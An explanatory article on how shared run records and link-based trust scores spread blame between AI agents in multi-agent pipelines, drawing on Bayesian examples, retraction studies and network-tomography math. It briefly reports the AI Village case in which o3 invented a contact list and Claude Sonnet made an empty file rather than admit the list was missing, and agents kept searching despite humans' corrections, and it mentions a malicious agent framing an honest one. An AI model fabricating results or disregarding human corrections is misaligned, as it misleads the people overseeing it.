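# Reputation contamination: judging AI agents by records they share with others

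## What does it mean for one agent's failure to contaminate another's reputation?

Reputation contamination happens when one AI agent's conduct changes another agent's reputation. Typically, a weak agent makes a joint task fail, the failure goes into a record that several agents share, and whoever reads the record later thinks less of the agents that did their part correctly. A poor agent can also look good because it worked with good ones.

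An agent here is a language model inside software that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define agents by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. A pipeline is a group of agents working on one task, each using what earlier ones produced. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a typical one, in which a Researcher hands its text to an Analyst, the Analyst to a Writer and the Writer to a Reviewer, and each sees only the text of the agent just before it. The log of such a run, called its trace, records which agent received what, which produced what, and in which order. A reputation score summarises an agent's past record for someone deciding whether to rely on it.

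Teams of agents are less common than the research literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that they had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent often starts several others and gives each a piece of the job.

### Who judges agents by their past runs

The usual judge is an orchestrator, a program (often an agent itself) that splits up a task and picks a worker for each piece. Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, spell out one way of doing this. For each candidate their orchestrator computes

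suitability = λ₁·M + λ₂·(ρ·M) − λ₃·L

where M measures how well the agent's skills match the task, ρ is its reputation score between 0 and 1, L is its current workload and the λs are weights. Higher suitability gives a better chance of getting the job. Afterwards the orchestrator combines success, quality, skill match and punctuality into a performance figure P and updates the score:

new ρ = η·ρ + (1 − η)·(P − κ·Ω − μ·Ψ)

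η sets how much of the old score is kept, Ω is the agent's failure rate over its whole history, Ψ is an average of recent trouble, and κ and μ are weights. A single failure therefore hurts the agent's score through P at once, through Ψ while it is recent, and through Ω for as long as the history lasts. The formula does not account for whether the agent caused the failure. In the tests, adding reputation to skill matching raised the success rate modestly, from 89.1% to 90.4%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points between simulation runs.

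Other systems have no orchestrator. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced one such system in *AgentNet*. Each agent carries a list of numbers that estimate its ability at different kinds of work, and each link between two agents has a weight. After a task, the system updates each participating agent's ability estimates, based on the operations that agent completed successfully and the quality of the results. It also moves each link's weight towards a measure of success and cuts links whose weights fall too low. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) note in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* that this learning happens in a training phase, on tasks with known answers, and that the estimates then stay fixed. An agent that leaves training with an unfairly low estimate therefore keeps it.

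Open marketplaces are the third setting. *TrustFlow* (2026) considers a user who must choose one agent among millions, and proposes treating a paid delegation from one agent to another as a sign of trust. Public registries of agent ratings already exist. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that reputation signals can determine who gets future work even where a network cannot establish who contributed what.

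In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) separate reputation, the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, which in their usage is a private threshold that each delegator (the party handing over the work) sets for the job at hand. Contamination changes an agent's reputation, but whether the agent then loses work depends on the delegator's threshold. An agent whose score drops from 0.86 to 0.63 still meets a threshold of 0.6 but no longer meets one of 0.8.

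### A joint failure counts against everyone present

Those two numbers come from an example in which agents A and B each do their step correctly 95% of the time and agent C does so 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and a run succeeds only if all three are right, so the probability of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 63%. If the scorer records only whether each run succeeded, all three agents score 0.63. If an agent as good as A replaces C, A's score rises to 0.86, even though A works exactly as before.

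| Team | Score of every member |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.63 |
| A, B and a third agent at 95% | 0.86 |
| A and two agents like C | 0.47 |

Out of 1,000 runs with B and C, about 368 fail, and A did its step correctly in about 318 of those. So most of the failures on A's record are due to other agents' mistakes. Even with the best team in the table, A scores below its true rate of 95%, because good partners sometimes fail too.

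This kind of contamination depends on what the scorer looks at. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish outcome-level monitoring, which checks only the final result, from process-level monitoring, which follows the intermediate steps and takes more resources. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reviews methods for assigning credit more finely. These methods either need extra models, labels or executions, or work only where a single agent keeps returning to the same state, and they can still attribute a failure to the wrong step.

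### Bad input becomes bad output under another agent's name

Grading each agent's own output, as DART does, removes the problem in the table. But an agent may still produce a wrong result because an earlier agent gave it one, and the error is then attributed to the later agent.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave a receiving agent a question and the evidence it needed, then compared its answers with and without a message from an earlier agent. Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, the receiver answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases. With the message, it got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. The researchers audited 82 of the reversals and found that the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer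 in 77. The main sender was gpt-4o-mini, a weak model by the standards of late 2026. Stronger senders made fewer mistakes and so did less damage, but receivers still copied some of their mistakes.

The A, B, C example is therefore simplified in assuming independence. If C comes first and A works from C's output, some of C's errors become A's errors, and a scorer who inspects A's step will find a real mistake.

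A's own conduct played a part in that case, because it had the evidence and did not use it. But a rule of ignoring earlier agents would make things worse. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered the receiver's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on the benchmarks where Gong and colleagues tested this. They also found that an explicit instruction to put the evidence first did not reduce the copying. It seems fair to call this contamination, though a more robust agent would have been less affected.

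The origin of a failure is harder to see when it lies many steps back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs, in which the median failure surfaced five recorded hops after the error that started it. A check at the end may come too late to help. In the financial-analysis pipelines of *The Hallucination Snowball*, final verification lowered the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%. An attacker can exploit the difficulty of tracing a failure to its origin. Laws and colleagues describe a malicious agent that gets an honest one to deliver the false answer, so that the honest agent appears to be the source.

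### A score falls because a partner's score fell

Contamination does not even require a joint run. Some scores depend on the links between agents, in the manner of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the pages linking to them. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, explain the principle: a rating counts for more when the rater has a high reputation, and the rater's reputation depends in turn on its own raters. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) proposes a score of this type for AI agents,

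T = α·W·T + (1 − α)·e

where T is the list of all agents' scores, W holds the weights of the links, e is a base level of trust and α sets how much the links matter. Suppose that α is 0.85 and that half the link weight in A's score belongs to C. If C's score falls by 0.2, A's falls by 0.085 straight away (0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2), and further as the change travels round the network. A has done nothing in the meantime, good or bad.

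Wu and Konstantinidis go further and deliberately pass penalties backwards. In their system, RepuLink, agents can vouch for one another. When an agent collects bad ratings, the agents that vouched for it lose reputation, and so do the agents that vouched for those agents, with a smaller penalty at each step. This is meant to make vouching risky, since colluding agents could otherwise praise each other without risk. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable. Vouching is an agent's own act, so the agent can reasonably be held responsible for a careless recommendation. The case for penalizing an agent two or three steps back is weaker, because it may never have dealt with the offender.

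### When a weak agent gains

All three mechanisms can also make an agent look better than it is. In the example, C scores 0.63 beside A and B, while A scores 0.47 beside two agents like C, so a client comparing the two records would hire the worse agent. C's score still cannot exceed its true 70%, because no run succeeds unless C is right. It could exceed 70% if other agents could repair C's mistakes. If A and B never erred and a reviewer fixed half of C's errors, runs would succeed 85% of the time and C would score 0.85.

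In experiments by Gong and colleagues, messages also corrected answers that the receiver would have got wrong alone, and a scorer grading outputs would credit the receiver. RepuLink rewards agents for vouching for others that go on to do well. It also rescales all scores to a fixed total, so when one agent's score falls, the others rise slightly.

### Four questions that a score may be answering

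Whether a score is unfair depends on its purpose, and people who ask "whose fault was it?" may want any of four things. A real case helps to separate them. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. As Reid and colleagues recount, o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof, and four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them that the list did not exist.

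*Who caused the failure?* The invention came from o3, but the empty file helped it persist. Reid and colleagues list three reasons why a cause may be hard to name: the trace has gaps, the trace is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or no step was decisive because many individually reasonable actions added up to the harm. In 26 of the 95 failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, independent fault also contributed.

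Sonnet did not start the trouble, but an agent asked to look up a missing list has a duty to say that it is missing. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) distinguishes blame for outcomes from blame for breaking rules, and concludes that no single method of attributing blame is best. Blame can also depend on what the agent knew when it acted, as it does in some of the definitions of blameworthiness discussed in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Tomašev and colleagues worry about "unfair reputational damage" to a trustworthy agent that faithfully carries out a human's malicious instructions.

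Forecasting who is likely to fail next doesn't require deciding who was at fault. The 0.63 is the right forecast for the next run of A, B and C together, and it goes wrong only when a client reads it as a forecast for A working with other agents. Economists call the underlying difficulty adverse selection. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* illustrates it with defective holiday flats, whose quality the seller knows but the buyer cannot inspect.

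*Whom would a penalty improve?* This question concerns hidden effort, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* isolates the problem by assuming that everyone already knows how able the sellers are, so the reputation system serves only to make them try harder. If C fails 30% of the time because it skips checks to save money, a lower score might lead its operator to restore them. If C can't do better, the penalty only sends the work elsewhere, which may still be worth doing. The AI Village eventually banned o3 after months of false information, and the ban protected the other agents whether or not it could have improved o3.

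## Why does blame fall on partners who did nothing wrong?

An observer who sees only that a run failed cannot rule out any agent as the cause, and so reasonably becomes more suspicious of all of them, including those that did their part correctly. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Agents A, B and C from the earlier example make mistakes in 5%, 5% and 30% of runs. Any one mistake ruins a run, and 36.8% of runs fail. For A the rule gives

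P(A erred, given a failure) = P(failure, given that A erred) × P(A erred) / P(failure) = 1 × 0.05 / 0.368 ≈ 14%

B's figure is also 14%, and C's is 0.30/0.368, or about 81%. C has the worst record and draws most of the suspicion, but a single failure still raises suspicion of A from 5% to 14%.

The three figures add up to about 109% because more than one agent erred in roughly 8% of failed runs, and each of those runs counts towards the figure of every agent that erred. The chance that A *alone* was at fault is 9%.

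Over many runs, this observer treats A fairly. In 1,000 runs, it attributes about 50 mistakes to A, which is how many A makes. The observer can still be badly wrong about a particular run, and it is right on average only because it knows the true error rates.

A weak partner also reduces the suspicion of A after a failure. If a third agent at 95% replaces C, only 14% of runs fail, but the suspicion of A after each failure rises from 14% to 35% because there is no longer an obvious suspect.

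### A newcomer takes suspicion away from a weak partner

Now suppose A is new and has no record. It still errs in 5% of runs, but the observer doesn't know that and has to assume an error rate, perhaps the average for new agents.

| Error rate the observer assumes for A | Suspicion of A after a failure | Suspicion of B | Suspicion of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the true rate) | 14% | 14% | 81% |
| 20% | 43% | 11% | 64% |
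| 50% | 75% | 7% | 45% |

An observer who assumed that A errs in 20% of runs, and never revised that assumption, would attribute about 157 mistakes to A over 1,000 runs, roughly three times the 50 it made. The same observer would attribute only 236 mistakes to C, which made 300.

The observer can be reasonable and still blame a good partner. If new agents really do err 20% of the time on average, its estimates are right for new agents as a group, but it suspects the good ones too much because the bad ones raise the average. Repeated runs can correct this error if A's partners vary enough.

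### Evidence from retracted papers

Scientists face the same problem when a journal retracts a paper as unreliable. The failure is public and attributed to the whole team, and readers often cannot tell which author caused it.

Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, studied 276 retractions of team papers, involving 732 authors. They left out authors with several retractions and cases in which the authors had reported the error themselves. They measured citations to papers that the authors had published before the retraction. Those papers had not changed, so a fall in citations should reflect a change in readers' opinion of the authors. They compared each paper with two others from the same field and year whose citation histories closely matched its own.

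Citations to the earlier work fell by 4.8% in the first two years and by 13.0% after five years or more. Authors of average standing lost 10.8%, while the most eminent tenth lost little or nothing. Ordinary authors lost the most when they had an eminent co-author. When standing was measured by the h-index, which combines a scientist's output and citations, they lost about 15% more than eminent authors with eminent co-authors. This result is less certain than the others because it was significant at the usual 5% level on only one of the three measures of standing.

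The researchers also looked at "rookies", co-authors with no earlier publications. For an ordinary author, having only rookie co-authors, rather than no rookies, offset 88% of the loss. This is consistent with newcomers absorbing blame, but the evidence is indirect because the method cannot measure losses for rookies, who have no earlier papers. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that researchers with retracted papers, particularly the less experienced ones, often leave scientific publishing. That could also be because they absorb blame, although some of those junior researchers may have done the faulty work.

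To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues propose a Bayesian model with two types of author, of whom the low type makes serious mistakes more often than the high type. An author's reputation R is the probability that readers assign to the high type. A paper by two authors is false if either contributes something false, just as one mistake ruins a run. After a retraction, the first author's reputation becomes

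new R = R / (R + λ·(1 − R))

where λ is the probability of a false paper if this author is the low type, divided by the probability if the author is the high type. The value of λ depends on the co-author. Take error rates of 5% and 30%, like those of A and C. With a co-author who is certainly the high type, λ is 3.4, and an author with a reputation of 0.5 drops to 0.23. With one who is certainly the low type, λ is only 1.5 and the author drops to 0.40, because the co-author already offers a good explanation for the failure. An author who starts at 0.95 keeps at least 0.85 in either case.

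The researchers devised the model after seeing the results, so the fit between the two is only weak support for it. They also tested a rival explanation, that eminent authors escape blame because they direct research and leave the error-prone technical work to others. If so, an author's standing when the work was done should matter most. But standing at the time of the retraction protected authors on two of the three measures, and standing at the time of publication did not.

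### Knowing who was at fault does not always clear the others

By Bayes' rule, an observer who learns that C erred should lower their suspicion of A from 14% back to 5%, since C's mistake explains the failure by itself.

Jin and colleagues tested this with authors who had several papers retracted, each written with different people, so that the common author was the obvious suspect. These authors lost many citations, while their co-authors gained some, perhaps because of the publicity. Prior standing no longer had a detectable effect.

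Known culprits do lose reputation. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that citations to the earlier work of faculty members with a retracted paper fell by 10% on average, relative to similar authors without one. In cases of fraud or misconduct, the drop was especially large for eminent scientists. This seems to conflict with the finding about eminent team members, but Jin and colleagues point out that Azoulay and colleagues mostly followed one principal author per retraction, in cases where it was usually clear whom to blame. A strong reputation diverts suspicion while the culprit is unknown, but it doesn't protect someone identified as the culprit, who also has more to lose.

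Other evidence suggests that naming the culprit isn't enough to protect their collaborators. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens examined 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, had found a scientist guilty and published the name. They compared 856 scientists who had written papers with the guilty person in the preceding five years, but had no part in the affected work, with 1,149 collaborators of scientists with similar grants. Even after they excluded every paper written with the guilty person, the collaborators' citations per paper fell by 8–9% relative to the comparison group. The least cited quarter lost 34%, while the most cited quarter had no significant loss.

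The collaborators published as much as before, so reduced effort doesn't explain the drop. The result depends somewhat on the counting method. The main analysis assigns each citation to the year the cited paper appeared. When Hussinger and Pellens used the year the citation was made, only one of four versions of the analysis showed a significant fall. The main measure also covers papers written after the scandal, whereas Jin's group looked at papers written before it. This may partly explain why innocent co-authors gained in one study and collaborators lost in the other.

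Citations only roughly measure what matters to an agent, which is whether anyone still chooses to work with it. Hussinger and Pellens cite research finding that Hollywood actors during the Red Scare were less likely to get film roles if they had merely been associated with someone on the blacklist. In *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author’s Collaboration Network*, however, Sharma and Mukherjee (2023) inferred from 5,972 retracted papers that stigma rarely affects collaboration. Authors with a retraction had about 25 direct collaborators on average, against 20 for co-authors who never had one. But Sharma and Mukherjee compared the two groups year by year, not the same people before and after a retraction. The gap may exist because authors who work with more people have more chances to end up on a bad paper.

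### When a partner's failure is real evidence

The calculation for A, B and C shows that an observer should not hold a partner's record against an agent if the agents' abilities are unrelated, but sometimes they are related.

One reason is that partners may choose each other. Suppose that half of all agents are careful and half careless. If an orchestrator pairs them at random, learning that one agent is careless leaves the chance that its partner is careless at 50%. If agents pick their own partners, and 70% of pairs consist of two agents of the same kind, the chance rises to 70%. Partners may also run on the same language model, in which case a weakness of the model that appears in one may well appear in the other.

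An agent may also have had the job of checking its partner's work. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of mistakes and a careless one misses 60%. If A misses one of C's mistakes, the chance that A is careless rises from 50% to 75%. This is evidence about A's own conduct, as it was when Claude Sonnet created an empty file instead of reporting that the contact list was missing. The missed mistake counts against A only if A could have seen it. In a pipeline where each agent receives only the previous agent's text, a Writer can hardly notice that the Researcher misread a source.

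Without a link of this kind, association is weak evidence against a partner. Hussinger and Pellens accept that readers may be rational to avoid a cheat's former collaborators, because nobody can verify every result and a connection to fraud is an easy warning sign to check. Readers may also see colleagues avoiding someone and assume that those colleagues know more. But Hussinger and Pellens consider most of this avoidance wasteful, since an earlier collaboration has no bearing on whether the ignored research is valid. Copying makes the problem worse. If ten delegators each mark an agent down because the others have, the record seems to hold ten pieces of evidence when there may be only one.

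### How language models treat a partner that has failed

Many observers who judge AI agents are AI agents themselves, and they may not follow Bayes' rule. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested six models in a survival game with four players. Each player has an arithmetic puzzle, and the group escapes when someone submits a password made of all four answers. A player can pay a coin to see another's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the player who submits it, and if nobody submits one, a random player dies. Three players run the model under test. The fourth follows a script, and when it answers wrongly, the others have to infer this from conflicting answers or a death.

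Chen measures trust by how rarely players pay to check a teammate. The baseline is the same model without memory of earlier games. The table shows each model's average number of checks per game without memory, with a scripted partner that was always right, and with one that was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten. The last column gives the approximate number of checks on innocent teammates, which is the number of all checks multiplied by the share not aimed at the scripted partner.

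| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong once | Checks on innocent teammates, always right → wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 → 4.0 |

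The four more capable models learned to check a reliable partner less, cutting their checks by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks only slightly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. After an early failure, the models checked less as the partner kept answering correctly, but most did not return to the low level within the eleven games. All six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the differences between them matter more here than their names.

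Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro direct their suspicion at the culprit, while the two Claude models re-check the whole team. This is true of how the models divide their checks compared with the memoryless baseline. GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at the scripted partner without memory and 48% after the failure, while the Claude models stayed at about a quarter. The last column suggests a different pattern for innocent teammates, since Gemini 3.1 Pro more than tripled its checks on them and Sonnet hardly changed its own.

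So one agent's failure can bring more scrutiny on others that did nothing wrong, at least in some models. This may not mean that the models think less of those others. A player who sees a teammate die from a wrong password may not know which of the four answers was wrong, and would then have good reason to check them all. The samples are small, with five series of games for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. No player could choose or reject a teammate, so the experiment could not test whether an innocent agent would lose work.

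The timing of failures mattered as well. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at the scripted partner when that partner failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when it failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. An observer who counted failures would treat both patterns alike, and one who gave recent failures more weight would be more suspicious when the second failure came in game 5. Chen suggests that the models remember the games as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "this partner is unreliable". The total number of checks was nearly the same in both cases, so more of them fell on innocent teammates when the failures were spread out.

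Whether a good start protected a partner depended on the model. Chen compared partners that failed in games 1 and 2 with partners that failed in games 4 and 5, after three correct games. By the end of the series, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at the partner that had started well (39%, compared with 55% for the one that had failed early), much as readers forgave eminent scientists. GPT-5.1 aimed a larger share at the partner that had started well (92%, compared with 82%), and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro.

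Too much suspicion also hurt the whole team. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked everyone constantly, had the lowest score in every condition. In the conditions with failures, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. However, the game penalizes waiting, and the same caution could help in a task with no deadline where mistakes do more harm.

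## Can enough joint runs tell good agents from bad ones?

An observer can use a log of joint runs to work out how reliable each agent is, but only if the agents have worked in enough different combinations. After a single failure, Bayes' rule gives every agent involved some probability of being at fault. Over many runs, the observer can compare how two agents do with the same partner, and a lasting difference suggests that the cause is one of those two agents rather than the partner.

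Engineers solve a similar problem when they look for faulty links in a computer network. They send packets over routes made of several links and see only which packets arrive. Ni and Tatikonda (2008), in *Network Tomography Based on Additive Metrics*, use the fact that a packet gets through only if every link on its route works. If links fail independently, the success rate of a route is the product of its links' success rates, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The same holds for agents if a run needs every member. Writing r for the probability that an agent does its step correctly,

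log(team's success rate) = log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃ + …

Each team supplies one equation. With enough teams, algebra gives every agent's r, although nobody has looked inside a single run.

Suppose that A, B and C from the earlier example now work in pairs. Over a very long log, A and B succeed in 90.25% of their runs, A and C in 66.5%, and B and C in 66.5%. Multiplying the success rates of A's two pairs gives r_A² × r_B × r_C, and dividing by the success rate of B and C leaves r_A²:

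r_A² = 0.9025 × 0.665 / 0.665 = 0.9025, so r_A = 0.95

B's reliability is therefore 0.9025/0.95 = 0.95 and C's is 0.665/0.95 = 0.70, which are the true values. A scorer who averaged the success rates of each agent's two pairs would have given A 78% and C 66.5%.

### Which combinations are enough

The teams can be listed in a table with a row for each team and a column for each agent, with a 1 where the agent took part and a 0 where it did not. The equations have a single solution only if this table has full column rank, meaning that no agent's column is a weighted sum of the others. Ma and He (2020), in *Efficient Identification of Additive Link Metrics*, note that identifying every link in a network takes at least as many measurements as there are links, none of them derivable from the rest. Ten agents therefore need at least ten different teams. Running the same team again makes its success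 rate more precise but adds no equation.

Two agents that always appear together have identical columns, so no number of runs can separate them. Suppose the log contains only runs by A and B, which succeed 90.25% of the time, and runs by A, B and C, which succeed 63.2% of the time. C's reliability must be 70%, but A and B could both be 95% reliable, or A could be 100% reliable and B 90.25%.

Several fields have run into this limit. Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, gives the example of Henrik and Daniel Sedin, twin brothers and teammates who were almost always on the ice together, so a statistical model could hardly tell their contributions apart. Software testers use the term "ambiguity group" for parts of a program that run in exactly the same tests. *FDG* (2021) explains that such parts always get the same suspicion score. The same limit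 applies to *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), which adapts this kind of scoring to teams of AI agents. If two agents always work together, a score based only on which agents were active in failed and successful runs cannot distinguish them.

If every run pairs one Researcher with one Writer, a client can tell from the log whether one Researcher is better than another, but not whether Researchers or Writers cause more of the failures. Multiplying every Researcher's reliability by 1.05 and dividing every Writer's by 1.05 would leave each team's success rate the same. The log may be enough for a client who only has to choose a Researcher. A client who wants to learn more needs to know at least one agent's reliability from another source.

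### How many runs it takes

Even where a solution exists, it can be imprecise. With 100 runs of each pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for A and 3.7 for C. Testing each agent directly on 100 tasks would give 2.2 points for A and 4.6 for C. The joint log is more precise than the direct test for C because C takes part in 200 runs and its partners seldom fail. It is less precise for A because A's few mistakes are hard to distinguish from C's many. Matching the direct test of A would take about 530 runs of each pair. The log therefore gives the least precise estimates for reliable agents, which have the most to lose from a shared record.

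Two agents that rarely run with other partners are almost as hard to judge separately as two that never do. If the log holds 10,000 runs of A with B but only ten of A with C and ten of B with C, the estimated ratio of A's reliability to B's has a standard error of about 32%, and the 10,000 runs do not reduce it.

Sports analysts usually respond with ridge regression, which pulls every player's estimate towards zero, or the average. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) says this always produces a unique answer and reduces random error. Macdonald adds that it also introduces bias, but he considers the trade-off usually worthwhile. For two agents whose effects can't be separated, however, the method divides the credit equally. An equal split is a sensible guess if nothing else is known, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence against the better agent.

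Macdonald also got more precise ratings from the same games by counting shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. The standard error of one rating for the forward Alex Ovechkin fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Checking intermediate results could make agents' ratings more precise too, provided those results predict success.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculation assumed that errors are independent, that every team gets similar tasks, and that one mistake ruins a run. The table shows what the same formula gives when one assumption fails. On ordinary tasks, the true reliabilities are still 95%, 95% and 70%.

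| Situation | Success of AB | Success of AC | Success of BC | Estimates for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 90.3% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 95%, 95%, 70% |
| A and C tend to err on the same runs (correlation 0.25) | 90.3% | 69.0% | 66.5% | 97%, 93%, 71% |
| A and B get harder tasks when they work together | 81.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 90%, 90%, 74% |
| A repairs half of C's mistakes | 90.3% | 80.8% | 66.5% | 105%, 86%, 77% |

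If A and C share a base model and so tend to err on the same runs, the pair fails less often than it would if their errors were independent, and the formula overestimates A as a result. B is exactly as good as A but is rated almost four points lower because it doesn't share C's weaknesses. More runs would not correct this, and the pair results can't reveal it, since three equations with three unknowns have a solution whether or not the errors are independent. Runs with all three agents would provide only a weak check. They would succeed 65.5% of the time, while the estimates predict 64.4%, a gap too small to detect in 1,000 runs.

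The correlation of 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). It is the average for text answers when pairs of open-weight models judged the same claims. Agents in a pipeline do different steps, so their errors may overlap less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are more accurate.

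Mixing model families helps only partly. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activations, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Correcting for pairwise correlations isn't enough for larger teams either. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed the same mathematics problem 5.2% of the time, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%.

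*Harder tasks for better agents.* An orchestrator that trusts A and B may reserve its hardest tasks for them. In the table, each of them succeeds on 90% of those tasks, and their lead over C shrinks from 25 points to 16. Macdonald's hockey ratings deal with a similar problem by adjusting for opponents' strength and for where on the ice a player's shift begins. An agent system could adjust for difficulty too, but it would have to estimate the difficulty before the run. If it rated a task as hard because the team failed, the adjustment would discount the failures it is supposed to measure.

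If A works after C and fixes half of C's mistakes, the formula gives A a reliability of 105%, which is impossible and so at least shows that something is wrong. A arguably deserves extra credit for the repairs, but B's score also falls to 86%, unfairly, just because A helped C more than B did.

Repair matters much more in some teams than in others. In a reanalysis of 164 matched cases, *Global Coherence* (2026) found that removing the Planner or the Verifier lowered the pass rate by 11–14 percentage points. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, and found no case of an agent checking another's factual claim against a source. The assumption that one mistake ruins the run may therefore be more realistic between organisations than within a well-designed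 team.

A richer model could include a separate effect for each pair of agents, or attribute some failures to how the two interact. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) argues for such terms in basketball, because two players may do well together and less well apart. But ten agents form 45 pairs, so the model would have 55 unknowns instead of ten, and the log would need at least 55 different teams.

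### In long chains, an early agent's work may leave little trace

A recent experiment shows how weak the signal from one agent can become. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each message in a team's work contributed to the final result. They gave teams mathematics problems and had the first agent write four alternative messages for each problem. They then ran the rest of the team four times from each message and recorded whether the final answer was right.

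They then split the four re-runs in half and ranked the alternative messages within each half. The correlation between the two rankings, called split-half reliability, is close to 1 if the same messages rank highest both times and close to 0 if the order is random.

| Team | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| Chain of two agents | 0.64 |
| Two agents taking two turns each | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
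| Chain of three agents | 0.16 |
| Chain of five agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.01 |

The three-agent chain did worse than the team of four with parallel solvers, so the number of agents alone does not explain the fall. The main reason is that the variance in the messages' true value fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain. The variance due to noise also rose, but only from 0.023 to 0.049. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, and which restatement the others received made almost no difference. By the researchers' formula, reaching 0.64 there would take roughly a hundred or more re-runs per alternative in each half, instead of two.

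The experiment compared messages by one agent, all written by the same small model (Qwen3-4B), and did not test reputation scores. The messages may have been about equally good, and an agent that regularly misread the problem would probably stand out more. The figures also describe only the opening position and leave out problems on which all four alternatives did equally well in either half. Still, the researchers could hold the task fixed and change one message at a time. An ordinary log mixes tasks and teams, so modest differences between early agents should be even harder to detect from success and failure alone.

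### The lead agent dominates the team's score

Position also mattered when Shekkizhar and colleagues compared runs of the same scenario with different agents in each role. Replacing the lead agent, which contacts the others and submits the final work, changed the score considerably. Replacing the specialists raised the score about as often as it lowered it.

This was partly due to how the tasks were scored. In the legal tasks, a language model graded the final document against a list of criteria, and longer documents tended to score higher regardless of what the specialists had done. Some leads never contacted their specialists. One such run scored 0.75, and a system that copied team scores to every member would have credited its four specialists with work they never did. The specialists mattered much more when a task needed something only one of them had, such as web access.

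Other experiments have had similar results. In *AOrchestra* (2026), replacing the main agent with a weaker model while keeping the same model for the sub-agents lowered accuracy from 80% to 57%. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the sub-agents instead, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. When the lead reasoned step by step before acting, the scores on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, were 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6. When the same lead did not reason this way, they were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3. A good lead can thus hide the difference between a weak specialist and a strong one. All of these models are small by late-2026 standards, and the pattern may differ for stronger ones.

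Specialists can still matter. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the distribution of credit depends on how the team is changed. When they removed agents from teams with an orchestrator, a few indispensable roles received most of the credit. The credit was spread much more evenly when they kept every role and gave one agent a different model. A lead's high score may therefore reflect the importance of its role, so it's safer to compare leads with other leads.

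### Rotation, solo tests and known answers

Rotating partners creates the missing equations. The orchestrator can look for agents whose effects can't be separated using the log and replace one of them in some runs, without trying every combination. It should choose those runs at random, or differences in task difficulty will distort the comparison.

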